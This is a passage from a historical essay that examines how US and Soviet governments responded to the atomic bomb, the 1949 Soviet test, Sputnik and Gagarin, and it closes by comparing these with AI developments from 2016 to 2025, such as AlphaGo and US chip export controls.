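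*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Sears's work and looks at what people believed about the bomb itself. According to the article, people in the 1940s disagreed about whether it was an existential threat, either in the sense of endangering all of humanity or of requiring extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and budgets depended on nuclear weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unclear and hard to change by the time they are clear.

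Hiroshima left room for disagreement because it proved only that one bomb could destroy one city. American aircraft had killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries, and in 1946 the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs. A reasonable person could accept everything the bombing showed and still think that humanity would survive an atomic war. Believing otherwise in 1946 required a forecast about much larger arsenals, and a demonstration is supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

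Leaders disagreed less about whether the bomb required extraordinary measures than the article's claim suggests. Truman, Stalin and most of Congress all accepted such measures at the national level. They disagreed about giving up national control, and might have done so even if they had fully agreed about the danger. A leader who thought the bomb could destroy humanity might have been even less willing to trust a rival to give it up.

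The article also argues that governments kept nuclear weapons once the danger was clear because each government enjoys the benefits now and leaves most of the risk to its successors. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and 63% over a century. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war fairly likely to kill them, yet most have not named it among their country's biggest problems.

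This helps explain why nuclear weapons have persisted better than it explains the decisions of 1945 and 1946. Stalin ordered his crash program before there was any system of deterrence to preserve. He wanted to avoid being the weaker side, and he had just seen a rival use the weapon on an enemy.

Hiroshima therefore offers solid support for a limited version of the necessity claim. Stalin was suspicious and had excellent intelligence, but he did not order an emergency program until the United States had used the bomb. He would probably have built a bomb eventually even without Hiroshima. The American record gives the claim much less support, since the US government established most of its control over atomic energy before the bombing.

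Hiroshima left open how each government should respond, and both began with what they could do alone. Truman had a draft bill within weeks, and Stalin could expand an existing laboratory. Advocates of international control took seven months to produce a detailed plan, and they needed the consent of two governments that were already competing. An earlier plan would have been better received in Washington, but probably not in Moscow. Both states then adopted strict controls and used them to make more bombs.

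## What the 1949 Soviet test changed, and what waited for the Korean War

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. The explosion is a good case for testing whether a shock is enough to make a government act. It could change little about the legal control of atomic energy, which Congress had already made strict in 1946. But President Truman was holding down defense spending at the time, and if a shock were enough, this one should have made him stop.

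Truman responded to the 1949 Soviet test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but he asked for a large increase in the defense budget only after North Korea invaded South Korea that June.

### Radioactive dust over the Pacific

The Soviet government kept its test secret. Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, writes that the Soviets wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own program. They did not know that American aircraft were looking for radioactive debris.

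On 3 September an Air Force weather plane carried special filters on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactive traces on them. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 of the detection system's earlier alerts. This time, British aircraft collected more debris near Scotland, and the US Navy found some in rainwater. Laboratory analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb, and weather analysts traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The American detection network had been running routinely only since that spring.

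Some officials were slow to accept the finding. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, describes a cautious report that the CIA's director gave Truman on 9 September. It listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes of the contamination. Yet on 20 September the agency's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

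By then a panel that included Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer had examined the samples and found them consistent with an atomic bomb. David Lilienthal, now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, flew back from vacation to urge Truman to tell the public. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, reports that Truman was not certain the Russians had the bomb and wanted to wait. Britain had just devalued the pound, and a White House aide's notes in the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949) record his view that announcing the test as well would be "2 shocks too much". But about 300 people already knew, and one of the panel's scientists thought a leak was inevitable.

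On 23 September, Truman announced in a statement (Truman Library, 1949) that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union and had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy. Hewlett and Duncan think he may have written "explosion" instead of "weapon" because he still had doubts. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters that the news should surprise nobody, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949). Most newspapers reported it calmly. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy were more alarmed, and one cried, "My God, that must be Number Two!" when thunder interrupted their briefing.

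This makes it harder to use the 1949 test as evidence against the claim that a decisive demonstration is sufficient. The public saw no ruined city and had to take Truman's word for what had happened, and his officials tried to make the news sound unremarkable. A more frightening announcement might have produced a stronger reaction. But the people who set the defense budget had the full evidence, so the calm announcement can't explain everything they failed to do.

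### More bombs, then a bigger one

Truman's first decision after the test was to make more atomic bombs, under a plan that predated it. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, a letter from July 1949, he had asked a special committee to review a military proposal for about $300 million of new production plants. The Soviet explosion gave the proposal's supporters a new argument, and Truman approved it on 19 October. But he refused to ask Congress for extra money that autumn, partly because a last-minute request would make the government's reaction seem greater to the public than it was. The Commission had to begin with $30 million from its existing funds, although one of the plants might cost $350 million.

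The hydrogen bomb, which its developers called the Super, was a bigger departure. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones and can in principle be made as large as its builders like. A group at Los Alamos had been studying the theory since 1947. Truman apparently knew nothing about the Super until October 1949, when Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, raised it with a presidential adviser. Strauss wanted a "quantum jump" that would restore the absolute American lead.

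Senator Brien McMahon and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were soon campaigning for the Super. Oppenheimer, who chaired the Commission's scientific advisers, complained that Congress, "having tried to find something tangible to chew on ever since September 23rd", had now found it. His remark fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows well, because the Soviet test created demand for a response and the Super's supporters had a proposal ready.

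Oppenheimer's committee met at the end of October and gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but said nobody could be sure without building and exploding one (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that it would kill civilians on a vast scale, that American atomic bombs could already answer a Soviet Super, and that humanity would be better off if nobody demonstrated that such a weapon was possible. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing methods could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

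The commissioners were divided. Lilienthal told Truman that he and two colleagues opposed developing the Super at that time (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control first, and to build the weapon if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a Soviet Super without an American one would be "intolerable". McMahon saw no moral difference between one enormous explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

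The two sides disagreed mainly about whether American restraint would change Soviet behavior. The six advisers doubted that an American program would deter a Soviet one, but they could not promise that giving it up would stop one either. If Stalin would build the weapon regardless, renouncing it would give the United States only a moral advantage and leave the country relying on smaller bombs.

On 31 January 1950 a committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed the same day. He told the public, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), that the Commission would "continue its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, but in private he had approved only an effort to find out whether the Super was technically feasible. The Super's prospects at Los Alamos declined over the next few months,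 according to Hewlett and Duncan.

Nobody had demonstrated a hydrogen bomb when Truman decided to pursue one. The Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, which the United States already owned in quantity, but the test persuaded Truman because it showed that a rival could catch up quickly. His decision, like Roosevelt's approval of the atomic bomb in 1942, rested on a forecast and on fear of what an enemy might build.

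Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, in February 1950, according to the Office of the Historian. This was a few days after Truman's order, so the arrest can't explain it. Fuchs's spying helped explain why the Soviet bomb had come so early, since Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. It also weakened the advisers' suggestion that a Soviet Super might be more than a decade away. But the news did not change Truman's mind about the budget. On 1 March, Johnson gave the armed services a planning ceiling for fiscal 1952 that was slightly below the previous year's request.

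### A plan without a price

On the day he approved work on the Super, Truman also ordered a review of national strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. A group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote the resulting paper, NSC-68. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the Pentagon's official history (Poole 1998), reports that NSC-68 predicted the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and be able to devastate parts of North America. NSC-68 called for a rapid build-up of the whole noncommunist world. It included no cost estimate, but Nitze's group privately thought the military budget should rise from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

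Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had staked his reputation on holding down defense spending. When the group drafting NSC 68 tried to brief him in March, he banged his fist on the table, refused to hear the group's conclusions and ended the meeting after fourteen minutes. He later endorsed the paper because the Joint Chiefs supported it. Truman withheld his approval on 12 April and asked what the programs would cost, saying that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". The Budget Bureau objected that the paper relied too much on military force and underrated poverty and inequality as causes of communist revolutions. A committee began estimating the costs and planned to finish by August.

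The economy drive weakened that spring. In late April Johnson asked Congress for an extra $350 million, mostly for aircraft, and listed the Soviet explosion first among his reasons, which also included the communist victory in China. By late June a Senate subcommittee wanted to provide nearly $15.6 billion in new spending authority, compared with the $12.8 billion Truman had requested in January. But Truman had told reporters on 4 May, "The defense budget next year will be smaller than it is this year," and three weeks later he had repeated that the ceiling was in place.

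### What the invasion of South Korea released

North Korea attacked on 25 June 1950, and Truman had committed American forces by the end of the month. Fiscal 1951 began on 1 July, and the budget figures in Poole's history show how abruptly policy changed.

| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Soviet test's first budget | Congress's authorization for the three services, fiscal 1950 | $13.95 billion |
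| January 1950 | Truman's request for the services, fiscal 1951 | $12.33 billion |
| March 1950 | Johnson's planning ceiling for the services, fiscal 1952 | $12.16 billion |
| July 1950 | First wartime addition requested for fiscal 1951 | $10.49 billion |
| August 1950 | Second addition requested | $1.16 billion |
| December 1950 | Third addition requested | $16.84 billion |
| January 1951 | Total military appropriations for fiscal 1951 | $42.98 billion |

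The final total was more than three times Truman's original fiscal 1951 request of $13.1 billion, which covered all defense programs, including some outside the three services. Actual spending rose more slowly because factories needed time to fill orders. In April 1951 Truman estimated that the military would spend $19.4 billion in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion the next year, according to the Truman Library (1951). Inflation also reduced what the money could buy. Time's *Background For War* reported Senator Lyndon Johnson's complaint that rising prices had already cost the country the equivalent of 750 planes.

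Some of this money paid for the fighting in Korea, so the totals exaggerate the change in long-term policy. The plans for later years are better evidence. Just after the invasion, the Joint Chiefs set a goal of 10 Army divisions and 58 Air Force wings for fiscal 1952, in a study that did not yet take the war into account. By December the goal was 18 divisions and 95 wings. The National Security Council adopted NSC-68's conclusions on 29 September, two weeks after the American landing at Inchon, when the war seemed nearly won.

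Military plans kept changing in response to events. In November, when victory seemed close, the Joint Chiefs cut their 1952 personnel target by about half a million. Then a huge Chinese attack drove the American-led forces out of North Korea. The Chiefs restored their earlier goals, and the government moved the deadline for reaching them from 1954 to June 1952. In mid-December Truman declared a national emergency and announced selective wage and price controls. George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as Secretary of Defense, told congressional leaders that the Army lacked the legal authority to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Truman had taken no comparable legal step in response to the Soviet test.

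The invasion revealed no new technology, since North Korea attacked with tanks and infantry. It alarmed Washington because officials believed Stalin had approved it. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that communism had shown it was "willing to use arms to gain its ends". In April the Joint Chiefs had urged Johnson to plan for what the Soviet Union could do, because nobody could be sure what it intended. Truman did not budget on that basis until the invasion changed his view of Soviet intentions.

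### One cause, two causes or none

The Soviet test alone does not easily explain the whole escalation. The nine-month delay does not seem to have been just planning time, because in May 1950 Truman had read NSC-68 and was still promising a smaller budget. The test's effect is also hard to separate from that of the communist victory in China, which came within weeks of Truman's announcement and alarmed many of the same people. Burr, however, calls the test's effect on American military policy decisive, and he adds that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion. If he is right, the Korean War was partly a result of the test.

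The test may instead have led officials to prepare plans that the war then allowed them to carry out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) points out that Truman had not formally approved NSC-68 when the war began, and Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the attack. But they had little to carry out, because in June NSC-68 had no budget or agreed list of forces, and the military produced the large targets only after the invasion. An invasion would surely have raised defense spending even without NSC-68. Still, NSC-68 gave officials a reason to treat Korea as part of a worldwide danger, which probably explains why they planned for a larger military than the war itself required.

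The Soviet test probably moved the hydrogen bomb decision forward by a year or more, though nobody can say exactly how much. Others could argue that the bomb was coming anyway, since Los Alamos was already studying it and fusion experiments were planned for the 1951 weapons tests. Soviet scientists were interested in it too, so the United States could not have ignored it for long. But Truman apparently did not know about the weapon before October 1949, and Congress took a sudden interest in it after the Soviet test. None of this explains the defense budget.

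The second reading fits best, except for the hydrogen bomb. Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb after hearing from three advisers because the Atomic Energy Commission already had the laboratories and legal powers. Tripling the defense budget required money from Congress and a willingness to accept higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Stalin, who had no legislature to persuade, had begun mobilizing his economy for the bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. In a democracy, a shock may change a decision that a president can make almost alone, but leave budgets and emergency powers unchanged until something else happens. An observer could reasonably have called NSC-68 a failure in May 1950, but by December it was the basis of American rearmament.

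## What Sputnik changed, and how much was politics

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a 184-pound metal ball that carried a radio and could not harm anyone. Within a year the United States had created a civilian space agency and a military research agency, and had passed a law to fund science teaching. Unlike the 1949 bomb test, Sputnik was an achievement the Soviet government wanted everyone to know about. People around the world could pick up its signal, and President Dwight Eisenhower had no control over how Americans heard the news.

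Sputnik is a weaker case for the demonstration thesis than it first appears, because the government had begun some of the response years earlier and some of the loudest alarm came from people who stood to gain from it.

### A top priority since 1955

Eisenhower gave missiles top priority about two years before the shock of Sputnik. The National Security Council's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) lists his decisions. In September 1955 he gave the intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union, "the highest priority above all others". The stated reasons were known Soviet progress and the danger of the Soviet Union having such a missile well before the United States. That December he gave the same priority to a shorter-range missile. As with the atomic bomb in 1942, fear of a rival was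 enough to start a large program.

By the summer of 1957, Eisenhower was trying to save money on ballistic missiles. On 5 August he approved a plan to cut most overtime on two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, and to limit their production to what the tests required. He kept Atlas, the main intercontinental missile, at the highest priority but lowered the priority of Titan, its alternative.

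The American satellite was public knowledge too. Eisenhower's press secretary had announced it in July 1955 as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* describes two further aims. The United States wanted the prestige of being first, and it wanted other countries to get used to satellites passing overhead so that they would be less likely to object to later American satellites photographing Soviet territory.

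In August 1955 a committee chose the Navy's Project Vanguard from three satellite designs. The Army had offered to put a five-pound satellite on a missile it already had. Vanguard needed a new rocket but would carry much better instruments. By April 1957 its estimated cost had risen from $20 million to $110 million, and Eisenhower complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their equipment.

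The Soviet launch did not surprise US intelligence. In July 1957, the CIA told the Defense Department that a launch might come by mid-September. Six days after Sputnik, the agency's director told Eisenhower that it "had not come as a surprise", according to minutes of the National Security Council (1957).

The best evidence that the display itself mattered comes from comparing Sputnik with a missile test six weeks earlier. On 21 August the R-7, the Soviet intercontinental missile, made its first successful flight. The Soviet government announced the test on 27 August, and many Americans did not believe it. Their doubts became hard to sustain in October, when a modified R-7 launched Sputnik. The August flight mattered more militarily because it tested the weapon itself, but people had only the Soviet government's word for it. The comparison is imperfect, since a satellite also makes a better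 newspaper story than a missile test. Still, it suggests that a demonstration people can check has an effect that an announcement lacks.

### What followed within a year

Eisenhower's first practical step was to revive the Army satellite plan he had passed over. On 8 October he asked for the Army to prepare a satellite rocket, and the order reached its missile agency in Alabama a month later. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket exploded in front of invited reporters after rising about three feet. The Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the order arrived. The Army could move that fast only because its engineers had wanted to launch a satellite since 1955.

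The Gaither report reached Eisenhower on 7 November 1957, four days after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite. He had asked a committee of outside experts to study civil defense that spring, so Sputnik did not cause the report, but it made the report's readers more anxious. The committee exaggerated Soviet missile strength and recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly half of it for fallout shelters, which Eisenhower declined to build.

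| Response | Date | What it built on | New or faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | January 1958 | The Army's 1955 satellite plan | Revived |
| Wider list of top-priority missile and space programs | January 1958 | The priority given in 1955 | Faster, and a reversal of recent economies |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | February 1958 | Research run by each armed service | New |
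| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), with $331 million for fiscal 1959 | Law signed 29 July 1958 | A civilian aviation research agency founded in 1915 | New powers for an existing body |
| National Defense Education Act, about $1 billion over four years | 2 September 1958 | School-aid bills that had failed | New |
| National Science Foundation budget above $130 million | Fiscal 1959 | About $40 million in fiscal 1957 | Faster |

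The missile decisions show the acceleration most clearly. In January 1958 Eisenhower put seven entries on the highest-priority list, including Titan, which he had been economizing on five months earlier. The planned force of intercontinental missiles grew from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958 and 27 in January 1960. Titan accounted for most of the increase, going from four squadrons to 14. But Sputnik shouldn't be credited with all of these squadrons, because the later decisions came after two years of further tests and political argument.

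The education law was the sharpest break with the past. Opponents of federal aid to schools had blocked it for years in disputes over racial segregation, religious schools and local control. The new bill's supporters presented it as a defense measure, put "defense" in its title, and won the first House vote by 266 to 108. This was a successful securitizing move on a subject far from rockets, because citing a threat to the nation persuaded Congress to approve spending it had refused on ordinary grounds.

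Some historians think accounts of this period give Sputnik too much credit. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues against treating Eisenhower's space policy as merely a response to Sputnik. The missile and reconnaissance satellite programs began before Sputnik, which supports his argument. His argument is weaker for NASA, which Eisenhower accepted under pressure. Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, writes that Eisenhower "finally capitulated" on 4 February 1958 and asked his science advisers to design a space organization.

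### The bigger rise came after Gagarin

Most U.S. space funding between Sputnik and the Moon landing came after 12 April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Popular accounts often skip this event. On 25 May President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists the sums Congress made available each year, and the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* give NASA's share of federal spending from 1962.

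| Fiscal year | NASA | Military space programs | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $331 million | $490 million | 0.2% |
| 1960 | $524 million | $561 million | 0.4% |
| 1961 | $964 million | $814 million | 0.8% |
| 1962 | $1,825 million | $1,298 million | 1.2% |
| 1963 | $3,673 million | $1,550 million | 2.3% |
| 1964 | $5,100 million | $1,599 million | 3.5% |
| 1965 | $5,250 million | $1,574 million | 4.3% |
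| 1966 | $5,175 million | $1,689 million | 4.4% |
| 1970 | $3,746 million | $1,678 million | 1.9% |

More than four-fifths of the rise in NASA's share, from nothing in 1957 to 4.4% in 1966, came after fiscal 1961.

The budget requests suggest that Kennedy did more than continue the existing growth in NASA's budget, which was already rising by more than half every year. According to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*, the original request for fiscal 1962, which Eisenhower sent to Congress shortly before he left office, was $1.11 billion. That was only 15% more than the year before, so he was planning for growth to slow sharply. In March 1961, with Kennedy in office, NASA asked for $1.42 billion. The Budget Bureau allowed $1.24 billion and left Apollo, the program that later reached the Moon, at the $29.5 million Eisenhower had proposed. Congress eventually gave Apollo $160 million that year, and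 a supplement brought NASA's total to $1.8 billion.

Sputnik still contributed to the later rise in spending, because it had led to the creation of NASA, which was already working on human spaceflight and a very large rocket when Kennedy increased its funding. Truman also had an existing agency to turn to when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. A shock may leave behind an institution that makes the response to the next one cheaper and faster.

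Gagarin's flight doesn't explain Kennedy's decision by itself either. Five days later, US-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and their defeat badly embarrassed the new president. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), Launius attributes the Moon program to "hard-edged political reasons", mostly connected with the Cold War crises of those years. He finds no sign that voters demanded it. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority said Apollo was worth its cost only once, at the time of the landing in July 1969, when 53% did.

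### Whether the public panicked

Launius writes that "hysteria" is the only word that begins to capture the American mood on the day after Sputnik's launch in 1957, and he compares the effect to Pearl Harbor. But Begley, in *The Real Sputnik Story*, cites a Newsweek reporter in Boston who found "massive" indifference that same day, and argues that a myth replaced the reality within a week.

The surveys from the time are closer to Begley. International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) records a talk by the social psychologist Donald Michael, who had collected them:

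- About half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite six months before the launch. In Baltimore only about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and the launch hardly changed that.
- Gallup found that only about half of the people it asked were surprised, and that half of those in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had hurt American prestige. Sixty percent expected the United States to make the next great advance.
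- In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days.
- The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level.

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

His figures rule out mass panic, but he may have understated the concern they show. In the last survey, 49% of people thought the United States was behind a country that many Americans had regarded as technologically backward. The journalist Samuel Lubell also described people in New Jersey who seemed unconcerned but had misgivings. Most of these answers concern the first satellite, and people may have become more worried after the second one and the Vanguard explosion. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*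 uses letters that ordinary Americans sent to the media to show what frightened them. The letters are good evidence of real alarm but not of how common it was, because calm people seldom write to newspapers.

Michael's account of Washington is more important for the demonstration thesis than the poll numbers, because it suggests that a shock can move a legislature without first persuading the public. He said that politicians and officials judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage, and so thought people were much more aroused than they were. This is the reverse of the problem of the silent senators, since in 1957 many politicians believed that voters shared a worry most voters didn't have. That mistake could have affected legislation much as real public alarm would have, by making action seem popular and delay seem dangerous.

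A summary of the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), written within two weeks of the launch, reports that near-hysteria in the United States made friendly countries more worried. American leaders could point to their allies' concern as a reason to act.

### People with plans

According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the uproar over Sputnik took several days to build, as commentators worked out what the satellite meant. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, declared that the Soviet Union now had "the ultimate weapon". The editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week accused a clique on a golf course of making decisions that belonged to the people.

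Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, heard about Sputnik at his Texas ranch and, according to one of his aides, began planning an investigation that night. He opened hearings on 25 November, and his subcommittee blamed Eisenhower and the Republicans for underfunding and poor organization. Launius thinks Johnson was sincerely worried and also saw a political opportunity. Republicans had won power in 1952 partly by blaming Democrats for communist successes in China and Korea, and now Democrats could blame Republicans for a Soviet success. Kennedy later campaigned on a "missile gap" that did not exist. The Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s as weapons, because the missile took too long to prepare and was easy to attack.

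Even the officials at Eisenhower's council meeting on 10 October drew different conclusions from the same briefing. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said the Soviets had been "very helpful" because their satellite had crossed nearly every country without a protest, which set the precedent the United States wanted. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared that American scientists would get drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, who ran the Information Agency, suggested planning to win the next contests, such as putting a man in orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in everything, and told his officials to say they had a good plan and would stick to it.

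The lesson of Sputnik was not obvious, which supports the view that people who already have a plan decide what a shock means, and that the plan matters at least as much as the shock. The American response fits this view fairly well. The Army got its satellite, supporters of school aid got their law, and Democrats got an issue for the next two elections.

Sputnik's visibility helps explain why Eisenhower lost the argument. He was a famous general, and he was right that the satellite added little to the military threat. But some of his best evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, which he couldn't mention, while his opponents could point to a satellite in the sky.

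A defender of the demonstration thesis can fairly reply that nearly all these people had pressed the same plans before October 1957 and failed. The Army had lost in 1955. According to NASA's history of Vanguard, American satellite studies had gone on for nine and a half years before top officials gave them serious thought. Vannevar Bush had wanted a first budget of $33.5 million for a national science foundation, which received $3.5 million in its first full year. These people's ambitions had hardly changed by the autumn of 1957, so they can't explain why so many of them succeeded in the following twelve months.

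This reply seems right about timing, but it does not show that the event determined what the government did. Larson's proposal is a useful test because presidents considered something like it twice. Eisenhower turned down a contest for the Moon after Sputnik, and Kennedy chose one after Gagarin. Both decisions followed a spectacular Soviet first, but by 1961 the president had changed, the United States had just been humiliated in Cuba, and Gagarin's flight was one of a series of defeats. Eisenhower had told Larson that he could hardly disagree with him if the Soviets were to win every time.

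The same test counts against the claim that a shock is sufficient. Eisenhower, a popular president with a clear view of his own, kept civilian space spending below 1% of the federal budget for more than three years after Sputnik. He gave way on organization and education, where refusing would have hurt him more politically and agreeing meant giving up fairly little.

### A civilian agency and a faster race

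The response to Sputnik met few of the six markers of nuclear-style control. Congress created a dedicated agency, NASA, with legal powers and a budget. The 1958 space law also allowed security investigations of NASA's staff and contractors, which partly meets the marker for vetting. But the law required NASA to share information about its work widely, and it did not impose secrecy on space research in general. Companies built most of the rockets and spacecraft under contract. Congress did not ban private satellites, and the telephone company AT&T owned one by 1962. Spending reached an emergency scale only after 1961, if 4% of the federal budget counts as an emergency scale.

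In October 1957 Eisenhower told the Defense Department to study putting the missile programs into a single organization outside the armed services, "similar to the wartime Manhattan District", but he never created it. He did not want civilian space research run as a secret army project, and Launius says a low-profile research agency suited him partly because it would not worsen relations with the Soviet Union.

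One explanation for the low score is that Sputnik was a weaker demonstration than Hiroshima. It was sudden, public and hard to dispute, but people had to infer the threat to survival from the rocket that had carried it. Another is that Congress had few controls left to add to the dangerous technology, since the warheads were already under the Atomic Energy Act and the missiles were military secrets. The government also wanted other countries to accept satellites, so putting them under nuclear-style control would have made little sense. The case therefore can't show what Congress would have done about an uncontrolled technology that was plainly dangerous.

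Sputnik shows that a shock can speed up a race already under way. The launch made Americans fear they had fallen behind, but the race had started earlier, partly through mistakes. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, had used the 1955 American announcement of a planned satellite to win support for his own. He then received a report that wrongly described an American missile test in September 1956 as a failed satellite launch. Fearing that the Americans were ahead, he proposed replacing his large satellite with a simple one that he could launch sooner. He later moved the launch from 6 October to 4 October 1957 in case the Americans launched during a conference in Washington, although their Vanguard satellite was nowhere near ready.

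Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* says the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2, which they launched 30 days after Sputnik 1. That launch increased the pressure on Eisenhower, who was already adding the Army's satellite to his plans.

In March 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a measured pace in space, and he agreed. But the National Security Council's later *US Policy on Outer Space* described space as an area of "intense competition" in which people compared American and Soviet achievements. A president who accepted that description would find it hard to go slowly, because every Soviet first would look like an American defeat. Sputnik is a discouraging precedent for those who hope that a "Sputnik moment" for AI would make governments more cautious.

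In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, ten years after Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither had put any there, and the treaty did not restrict their intercontinental missiles.

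## How governments responded to AI's gradual, public progress from 2016 to 2025

Between 2016 and 2025, commentators called at least three AI events "Sputnik moments": a computer's victory over a champion at the board game Go, the release of a cheap but capable Chinese language model, and a largely automated hacking campaign. Neither these events nor the release of ChatGPT led any government to take control of AI the way governments had taken control of nuclear technology.

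That fits the demonstration thesis, since none of these events was a decisive demonstration like Hiroshima. But the strictest American security measure of the period doesn't fit the thesis well. The US government cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### Gradual, public and commercial

People who say that AI has had no Hiroshima usually mean that its progress was gradual, public and commercial. Each of these features could plausibly reduce alarm or increase it.

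Gradual progress lets people get used to one model before a better one arrives, and it also gives worried people time to write plans. In 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of language models, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, published papers on limiting China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing power. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, several of them then joined the Biden White House and turned their ideas into policy.

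Public progress makes a technology less mysterious. Most people knew the atomic bomb only from reports and photographs, whereas most chatbot users have seen one get something simple wrong. Openness can also reassure governments, because they have less need to guess what a rival is hiding. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Flyorov became alarmed because Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But a public result is harder to dismiss than a spy's report, and foreign governments can see it as easily as the government at home.

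Commercial progress gives customers and investors a reason to oppose strict controls. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the website warned the bill would let China take the lead. Companies also raise alarm when it serves their interests. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

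That official's reaction may matter more than the lobbying. The people who know most about advanced AI tend to work for companies that sell it, so listeners have a reason to discount even sincere warnings, one that Roosevelt did not have when Vannevar Bush advised him.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two years earlier, people had expected this to take another decade. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink their strategy.

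The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* offers a good explanation of why the AlphaGo match might have mattered more in Beijing than in Washington. Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. AlphaGo showed Chinese officials that AI was critical and that China was behind, and it did so in a game with thousands of years of history in China. Americans had no reason to feel behind, because an American company owned AlphaGo.

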